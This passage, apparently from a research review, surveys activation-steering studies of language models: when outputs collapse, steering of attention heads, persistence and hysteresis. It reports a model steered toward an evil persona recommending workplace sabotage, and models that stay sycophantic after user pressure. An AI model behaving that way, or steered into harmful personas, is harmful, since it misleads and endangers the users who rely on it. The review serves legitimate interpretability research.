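Liu expects the same limits to apply to ordinary steering vectors but has not tested this. A vector built from examples can change behaviour with a much weaker push. Gilg and colleagues reversed a model's choices with pushes of 6% of an activation's size, a cosine of only 0.06. Leckie and colleagues mostly used pushes of half the activation's size, a cosine of 0.45, to change how often a model switched between kinds of animal. A single neuron's direction is probably a less efficient way to reach most behaviours.

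### Predicting when the text will collapse

Liu steered 24 random neurons in each of eight models to find the strength at which the output breaks down. In seven of the models, the text broke down on average when the added vector was between 1.37 and 1.79 times as long as the activation. In Gemma-3-4B, it broke down at 0.31 times. Nearly all the length of Gemma's activations comes from a single dimension, so a vector that is short relative to the whole activation can still overwhelm the information in the other dimensions.

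Liu then recorded predictions for 15 new neurons, all linked to safety behaviour, before steering them. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 in the first four fifths of the layers. Eleven of the 15 predictions about whether a window existed were right, but always guessing "yes" would have got 10 right. Most of the predicted triggers were 0.45, while the measured ones ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. The theory therefore roughly predicts how strong steering can be before the text collapses, but is poor at predicting the strength needed to change the behaviour.

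Liu found three ways in which the window can close:

- The text collapses before the behaviour changes, as in Gemma.
- The model's own normalisation limits the neuron's influence. In Gemma, turning up a neuron never raised the cosine above 0.19. Adding the direction straight to the residual stream gets past that limit, but the text then collapses at about 0.3.
- The neuron sits so close to the end of the network that too few layers remain to turn its signal into behaviour.

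### One strength rarely suits every prompt

The usable range of ordinary steering vectors also differs between models. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered models towards and away from sycophancy. Less than 20% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were degenerate at multipliers between −2.5 and 2.5, but at least 20% were at −6. Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range, although it was the model most resistant to breakdown in Liu's tests. One possible reason is that the same multiplier can produce a larger change, relative to the size of the activation, in one model than in another.

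*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a model between calm and stormy prose, at strengths of 5% to 50% of the activation's size. The model moved easily from calm to stormy prose but was harder to steer back. The higher strengths were among the most effective, but the text became less coherent.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) shows formally that, in diffusion language models, each prompt has its own minimum strength for reaching the desired behaviour. If any prompt's minimum exceeds the largest strength that keeps every output coherent, no constant strength can work for all prompts. The minimum falls as the number of steps grows, much as Liu's language switch needed weaker steering when the text was longer.

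One remedy is to push each token's activation only as far as necessary. A method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures where each activation lies along the steering direction and sets a boundary. At full strength, it moves any activation below the boundary to the same distance above it. If the boundary is 5, an activation at 3 moves to 7, one at 4.8 moves to 5.2, and one at 6 stays where it is. Another remedy is to stop steering early. Prefix Steering, from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), adds the vector only at the first few positions.

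### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured both sides of the trade-off on the same scale. For each question, they took two matched answers, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They defined two quantities:

preference = log [P(target answer) / P(opposite answer)]

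utility = log [S / (1 − S)], where S = P(target answer) + P(opposite answer)

Preference measures which answer the model favours, and utility measures how likely it is to give either answer. As steering grew stronger, preference at first rose in a straight line, as Bigelow and colleagues had found, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Small changes to the model's weights gave similar curves.

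Their explanation is that activations from ordinary text lie near a curved surface within the much larger space of possible activations. A straight push eventually leaves this surface, and the later layers can no longer interpret the result reliably. They describe this loss with a validity factor D(m), which is near 1 close to the surface and falls towards 0 far from it:

preference = (a m + c) × D(m) + b

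Here m is the steering strength, a is the effect of each unit of steering, and b and c are constants. In their formula, steering affects utility only through D(m).

As an illustration, take a = 2, c = −4, b = 0 and D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/16), which is one of the shapes they allow:

| Steering strength | Validity | Preference, in nats | Share of the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −4.0 | 2% |
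| 2 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 6 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 84% |

The share is calculated over just the two matched answers. Raising the strength from 4 to 6 increases it by only four percentage points and reduces validity by more than a third of its value at 4. Above 6, the preference declines. Bigelow and colleagues similarly found that answers drift towards chance outside the moderate range.

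The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters when positive and negative steering have separate decay curves, and many other explanations could fit smooth curves equally well.

Wurgaft and colleagues provide more direct support for the curved surface. Besides steering along it, they chose a natural progression of outputs, such as from one day of the week to the next, and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay close to the curve that the model's ordinary activations follow.

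A fall in utility may also reflect a successful move to a different mode rather than incoherence. The measure counts only the two matched answers, so a model that wrote a fluent review in a completely different character could appear to have lost utility.

Part of the incoherence comes from the choice of vector. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to raise the model's preference for one answer over another while keeping both likely. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards many concepts, their vector for Gemma-2-9B scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction following and fluency. A difference-of-means vector scored 1.06, and the best earlier training method scored 1.56.

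### Steering three attention heads

Where steering acts also matters. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so a vector added there can disturb information unrelated to the persona. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce a persona and steered only those.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction representing a persona turned sharply at layer 20 and then stayed almost constant. Three of that layer's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, contributed most to the direction for all six personas tested, which included evil, humorous and passionate. Llama-3.1-8B also had three such heads, in layer 14. When the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and switched off these heads, along with similar ones in two nearby layers, the persona largely disappeared while the text stayed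 coherent. Prompts therefore seem to rely on some of the same heads as the persona direction.

The study compared places to steer by the average trait score each could achieve while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. Adding and removing each of the six personas gave 12 conditions per model. Steering the three heads was best in 11 of them for Qwen and 9 for Llama. For the humorous persona in Qwen, it achieved a score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for ordinary steering of the residual stream.

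The exceptions in Llama were attempts to add evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after the attention layer worked better than steering the three heads. For hallucination, the scores were 56.3 and 38.5 respectively. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

Izawa and colleagues also found that standard tests can miss a breakdown in the output. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than half a percentage point for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text had broken down. Perplexity did not reliably detect the breakdown either.

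Their own coherence score penalises invented facts and confusion as well as unclear writing, so a model that convincingly adopts a hallucinating persona will lose points. For such personas, a low score may partly reflect the persona rather than a breakdown in the output.

### Internal states that no prompt can produce

If steering pushes activations away from the ones that ordinary text produces, it might never put the model in a natural mode. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the probability of a steered activation exactly matching one produced by any prompt is zero, which seems to support this.

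The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The network uses only real-analytic functions, which are smooth enough for a power series to describe them near every point.
- The weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, and training then takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The steering vector is random, or is a difference of means with at least two examples in each group.
- The computer calculates with exact numbers, without rounding.

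The argument has four steps:

1. Take any two prompts, and measure the squared distance between the steered activation from one and the ordinary activation from the other.
2. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero.
3. Find one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. This rules out the first possibility, so a match between these two prompts has probability zero.
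4. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length. Adding up zero probabilities for all the pairs still gives zero.

A further theorem shows that even if a vector forces the two activations to match at one token, they almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues illustrated the result on three models with at most about a billion parameters. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead picked the token whose activation was closest at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even with strong steering.

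In one example, a user asked how to get ahead at work, and a model steered with an evil vector recommended sabotage. The nearest reconstructed prompt was the user's own question, which the unsteered model answered by recommending clear goals. But the search considered only prompts of the same length, so it excluded prompts that put an instruction before the question, which is a natural way to produce the evil persona.

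### What the proof leaves open

The theorem concerns only exact equality between steered and natural activations, so it implies little about behaviour. It would apply even to a push too small to change a single word of the output. It also gives no minimum distance between the two kinds of activation, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. Their proof doesn't account for rounding in real computers, although their experiments gave similar results on a model with heavily rounded weights.

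Exact equality would also be the wrong test of whether two internal states belong to the same mode, because many different states can produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. The proof builds on an earlier result that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Two differently worded instructions to talk like a pirate therefore put the model in different internal states, yet both make it talk like a pirate.

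The result therefore leaves open the possibility that steering can reach a natural mode, but it supports Mishra and colleagues' narrower warning that successful steering doesn't prove some prompt would have the same effect. They also argue that steering and in-context examples are different mechanisms, contrary to Bigelow and colleagues' account. But that account concerns the odds of different answers, and two mechanisms can change those odds in the same way through different internal states.

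### Steering that imitates prompts

A more useful question is how closely steering can match the effect of a prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with different instructions, such as to name a story's topic or its emotion. They looked for a single mathematical rule to convert the activations under one instruction into those under another.

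Ordinary steering, which adds one fixed vector, accounted for part of the change and made the model's answers more like those under the second instruction. But it shifts every activation by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same. An instruction to name the emotion also brings the activations for stories with the same emotion closer together. The researchers needed an affine map, which can also stretch the space and mix its dimensions, to come close to reproducing that effect.

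Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found another difference. They ran the same reply through a model with and without a persona instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They therefore trained a steering method that sets a separate strength for each token:

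new activation = activation + α × max(0, w · activation + b) × z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned parameters that determine which tokens to steer. If w · activation + b is 3 for one token and −1 for another, 3αz is added to the first token's activation and nothing is added to the second's. Training aimed mainly to reproduce the activations of the prompted model.

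They compared methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The average trait scores out of 100 were:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to imitate, equal strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained to imitate, token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
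| Trained to imitate, equal strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate, token-specific, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering with the usual difference-of-means vector appears far weaker than prompting when the outputs are equally coherent. Steering that imitates the prompt at every layer removes that gap. Setting the strength separately for each token helps a lot when steering at one layer, but makes little difference when steering at all of them.

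When Llama-3.2-3B was steered towards sycophancy, the token-specific method at all layers also closely reproduced the activations of the prompted model. From layer 10 onwards, its error was smaller than the difference between two equivalent prompts. Steering can evidently get about as close to a prompted state as another prompt would, even if an exact match has probability zero.

Steering at a single layer, a cruder method, initially moved the activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but in later layers the steered activations were closer than the unsteered ones. Activations that look unnatural where the vector is added can therefore become more natural before the model produces a word.

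Imitation requires a prompt that produces the behaviour, so it provides good evidence that steering can reach modes that prompts already reach, but no evidence about other modes.

Prompting also still works better than steering for some formatting instructions. With Gemma-2-9B, prompting reached 85.7% accuracy on 12 types of instruction, while the best steering method reached 71.9%. Some of these instructions contain details that vary, such as the number of sections to write, and a single vector for "use sections" can't specify the number. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five types with such details, token-specific steering at all layers beat prompting on three of four models. Combining prompting and steering raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the full set to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

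## Whether the new behaviour lasts

A model that steering has moved into a new mode may return to its old behaviour, either while the operator is still adding the vector or after the operator stops. Explicit recovery during steering is rare. After steering stops, some behaviours persist and others revert, which seems to depend on what remains in the conversation.

### Recovery while steering continues

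In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations. They added a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated concept at every token of the answer, using a strength that lowered the scores of first attempts to about 30 out of 100. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

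They call this endogenous steering resistance and count it when a response explicitly restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, so 3.8% of the responses met the definition. The share was under 1% for each of the other four models. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart.

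McKenzie and colleagues didn't measure silent recovery, in which a response drifts back to the question without an explicit correction. They tried a broader judge for this, but it scored gradual shifts much higher than human raters did. The true recovery rate could be well above 3.8%, and the restart counts might understate how often the smaller models recover.

To find out what triggers a restart, they took the off-topic openings of steered responses and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without the model detecting any steering. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. In comparable steered runs, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those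 restarts improved the answer.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, because the vector is still pushing it away. For 447 successful recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale:

| Steered text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written with no earlier text | 8.7 |
| Written after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
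| Written by the model after its own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the corrected text, accounts for about half of the improvement. The paper does not establish whether the other half comes from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that resists steering. Some of it may also come from selection, because all 447 episodes were chosen for having a last attempt that beat the first, while the continuations of the on-topic passage were not filtered this way.

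They also identified 26 features that responded differently to correct question-answer pairs than to shuffled ones. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the successful recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower the restart rate. The share of restarts that succeeded changed little, so the features seem to help start a correction rather than sustain it. Most restarts still occurred with these features set to zero.

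Training on artificial self-corrections had a similar effect. Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop whenever it went off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

These results may not carry over to personas. Steering toward an unrelated concept produces text that visibly fails to answer the question. But a model steered toward an evil persona can answer the wallet question and stay on topic, so its text may not contain the cue that triggers a restart.

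### How past steering can affect later text

Once the operator removes the vector, past steering can affect the next token only through the text already written and the stored activations of earlier tokens.

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards a persona at layer 24 or 28. With their main method, the push had practically vanished by the next token. They describe this as the model restoring its original state, but the architecture makes the fading almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence that the model resists a new persona. At each new token, layer 28 reads stored activations that were computed before the push at that layer. The push can reach later tokens through the layers above, or by changing which token the model writes, but it can't build up at layer 28 itself.

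Sun and colleagues then replaced the stored activations of a terse nurse persona with those of an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. The model produced 15.5 of the graduate's typical phrases per 100 words when they replaced layers 9 to 20, but almost none when they replaced layers 1 to 8. Stored activations can therefore carry a persona, although the replacements also contained traces of text that the model had written as the graduate. The researchers repeated the replacement at every step, so the experiment doesn't show how long the persona would last without it.

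A single edit can be enough to sustain some behaviours. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored activations once to make a model reason in steps. *One Token Can Be Enough* steers only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering. Even after a stretch of unsteered reasoning, it influenced whether a model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box.

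Attention explains how one edited token could replace many. For one attention head, with everything else held fixed, *One Token Can Be Enough* derives an approximate matching strength:

strength at one token = strength at each of several tokens × (total attention to those tokens / attention to the one token)

If the steered tokens together receive four times as much attention as the chosen one, the single edit must be about four times as strong. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, an edit of this strength matched the head's output most closely. But a match at one head doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and the study doesn't establish whether the effect lasts because of an altered internal state or because of the generated text. Researchers could separate these by running the finished text through the model again without steering, which rebuilds the stored activations from the text alone.

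Within the processing of a single token, the effect of steering also depends on the added vector until late in the network. Shih and colleagues added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, this removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted the vector at about layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) gives some evidence for more stable internal regions. It identifies basins for English and Chinese, and improves steering by choosing the strength that places an activation at the deepest point of the neighbouring basin. This supports the existence of separate regions for the activation at one token, but for the new behaviour to last, the activation at the next token would have to reach the same region without steering.

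### What happens after release

Liu tested persistence with the two neurons that switch addition to multiplication and English to Chinese. After steering stopped, the model kept multiplying in 8% to 33% of cases, but kept writing Chinese in 83% to 100%.

A control explains the difference. Without any steering, Liu's model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when given an opening in Chinese, and on none when given an ordinary English opening. The text already written is therefore enough to keep the model in Chinese, as the log-odds account of commitment predicts. A short piece of arithmetic probably does much less to make the model multiply again.

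If the neuron had switched the model between two stable internal states, its steering history should have kept it in Chinese even with the text held constant. The control produces the same persistence without any steering history. This doesn't rule out a contribution from stored activations, like the one in Beckmann and Butlin's "ghost in the machine" experiment. Either way, the memory is in the conversation's record, so a new conversation starts without it.

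Text in the new mode doesn't always keep the model in that mode. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models personas through prompts and found that the personas faded over long dialogues, as phrases typical of the persona became rarer and those typical of the default assistant more common. A model can easily continue in a language from the last few words, but a persona has to last through many questions that the default assistant could answer in much the same way.

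### Momentary switches and lasting escapes

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured persistence over longer runs, using injected text instead of steering. GPT-4o-mini received its own output as input for 30 steps. At one step, Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of outside text, or up to 3,000 in some runs. An automatic method clustered the resulting texts by content, and Kaplanski compared each run with one without an injection.

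When the loop appended each output to a growing transcript, half the runs ended in a different cluster from their comparison run after an injection of about 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation. This is only weak evidence of a low barrier, because two runs without an injection already ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Injecting 400 tokens raised that baseline rate by at most 32 percentage points.

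A lasting escape has to meet a stricter standard. The injection must move the run out of its original cluster, and the run must still be outside it at the end. A stricter version requires the run to end in the same cluster that it entered right after the injection. The results depended on how much of the transcript the loop kept:

| | Last 12,000 characters kept | Whole transcript kept |
|---|---|---|
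| Still outside the original cluster | 36% at 400 tokens | 50% near 400 tokens, 75–80% by 1,500 |
| Still in the newly entered cluster | about 16% up to 400 tokens | 50% near 1,500 tokens |

With the shorter memory, the injected text dropped out of the transcript within 10 to 15 steps. By then the model had written several replies under its influence, but these rarely kept the run in the new cluster. The highest rates of lasting departure also came from much larger injections, so longer memory may not be the only cause. With 400-token injections in both cases, keeping the whole transcript raised the rate only from 36% to about 50%.

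The threshold of 1,500 tokens is also rough, and could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000. The effects of larger injections at first seemed less lasting, with 32% of runs staying in the new cluster after 2,000 tokens. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the share rose to 46%, so most of the apparent decline came from the timing of the measurement.

In loops that replaced the old text at every step, the injected text itself became the next state, so a switch was automatic and these loops seemed far easier to redirect. When the model could see the injection but its own reply became the next state, the switching rate fell to between 12% and 32%. A high switching rate can therefore reflect how the surrounding software handles text rather than how easily the model leaves its current mode.

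The clusters describe the content of recent text, and a persona could stay the same while the topic changes, so the thresholds don't measure how many tokens it takes to change a persona. But steering experiments also need to distinguish switching from staying switched, and to compare against unperturbed runs.

### Steering as memory between conversations

If the effect of steering lasts only as long as the conversation's record, an operator could store the vector and apply it again later. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested this on Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Jumle recorded how a statement such as "I can't stand jazz music" changed the model's activations during a few follow-up messages. In a later conversation without the statement, the system added the stored change whenever the topic matched. About 98% of replies on unrelated topics stayed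 exactly the same.

The stored vector preserved facts poorly. When the prompt contained a fact such as the name of the user's dog, the models used it correctly in 96% to 98% of the replies that called for it. With the stored vector instead, they did so in at most 15% of those replies at any steering strength. Strong steering typically made the model repeat the name, as in "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Jumle explains that attention normally retrieves the part of a fact that each question needs, while a stored vector adds the same average change every time.

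Broad leanings, such as being a vegetarian or an early riser, did better. At moderate strength, the stored vectors moved recommendations in the right direction by 0.20 and 0.11 in the two models, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 for the original statement. At twice that strength, the main judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent. Three judges from other model families were less strict about coherence, and by their majority vote the gains were 0.36 and 0.28. The range of usable strengths is therefore narrow, but its width depends on the judge.

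A vector built from a statement of dislike can capture the topic without the attitude, depending on what researchers subtract. When Jumle subtracted the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan" from those for a dislike of jazz, the vector steered replies away from jazz. When the subtracted statements were dislikes of other kinds of music, the attitude cancelled out and the topic remained, so the vector steered replies towards jazz. In one reply, the larger model recommended "Jazz Classics". A stored persona vector could similarly bring back a character's favourite subjects without its attitude to them.

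This kind of memory doesn't show that a mode persists, because the system has to steer the model again each time. The results suggest that steering could restore a persona's general disposition in a later conversation, but its biography would have to be in the text. This matches Bas and Novak's finding that steering conveys traits better than identities.

### Hysteresis

A system has hysteresis if the threshold for entering a state differs from the threshold for leaving it. A steered persona would have hysteresis if bringing it out took a strong vector but a weaker one was enough to keep it. At strengths between the two thresholds, the model's behaviour would depend on whether the persona was already active.

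The log-odds formula shows how text alone could produce this. Suppose the persona's log-odds are 2m − 4 at steering strength m, and recent text adds 3 nats in favour of whichever character wrote it:

| Steering strength | New conversation | Assistant wrote the recent text | Persona wrote the recent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 99% |
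| 4 | 98% | 73% | 99.9% |

If the operator raises the steering strength during a conversation that the assistant began, the persona becomes more likely than not at 3.5. If the operator then lowers the strength, the persona stays more likely than not down to 0.5. A new conversation has no history, so the threshold is always 2.

Researchers could test whether the new behaviour lasts by raising the steering strength in small steps within one conversation, then lowering it again. At each step, they would let the model write for a while, then ask it the same questions about its character. They would ask these in separate copies of the conversation so that the questions don't affect what follows. Hysteresis would appear as a difference between the answers given at the same strength on the way up and on the way down. New conversations started at each strength should show no such difference.

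A gap could also appear just because the model responds slowly. Repeating the test with more text at each strength would check this, since a gap caused by delay should shrink. Recomputing the stored activations from the transcript without steering would then show how much of the remaining gap comes from the text.

No one appears to have published this experiment for a steered persona. Liu argues against hysteresis in the language switch because the model took longer and longer to start writing Chinese as the steering approached the minimum strength needed. That evidence is weak because systems with hysteresis also slow down near the point where their old state disappears, and Liu measured the delay only on the way into Chinese.

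The closest measurements come from experiments that change the text instead. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had simulated users insist on a wrong answer and then ask seven models to ignore the earlier pressure. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the wrong answer a probability 0.63 higher than it did without the pressure. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, asking the model to check itself, retracting the claim or adding a system instruction restored normal behaviour in only two or three, while removing the pressure from the transcript restored it in all 14. Shnaidman calls the leftover effect "sycophancy hysteresis", but the study doesn't measure separate thresholds for entering and leaving the behaviour.

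*Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's replies still differed from the original ones almost as much as before the restoration. The accumulated memories could have preserved the new behaviour, or the replies could have differed only because almost any change to the context can alter their wording. The study can't yet distinguish between these explanations. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), an agent's mood followed different paths when falling and when recovering. But the researchers had given the agent an external mood variable with built-in inertia, and the gap between the paths grew as they increased that inertia.

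A test on personas would directly address Beckmann and Butlin's claim that persona space has separate basins with natural boundaries. A gap that remained however slowly the steering strength changed would support their claim, at least for the model together with its transcript. The drift data in *The Assistant Axis* suggest that any gap may be small in ordinary conversation, where the user's latest message mattered most.
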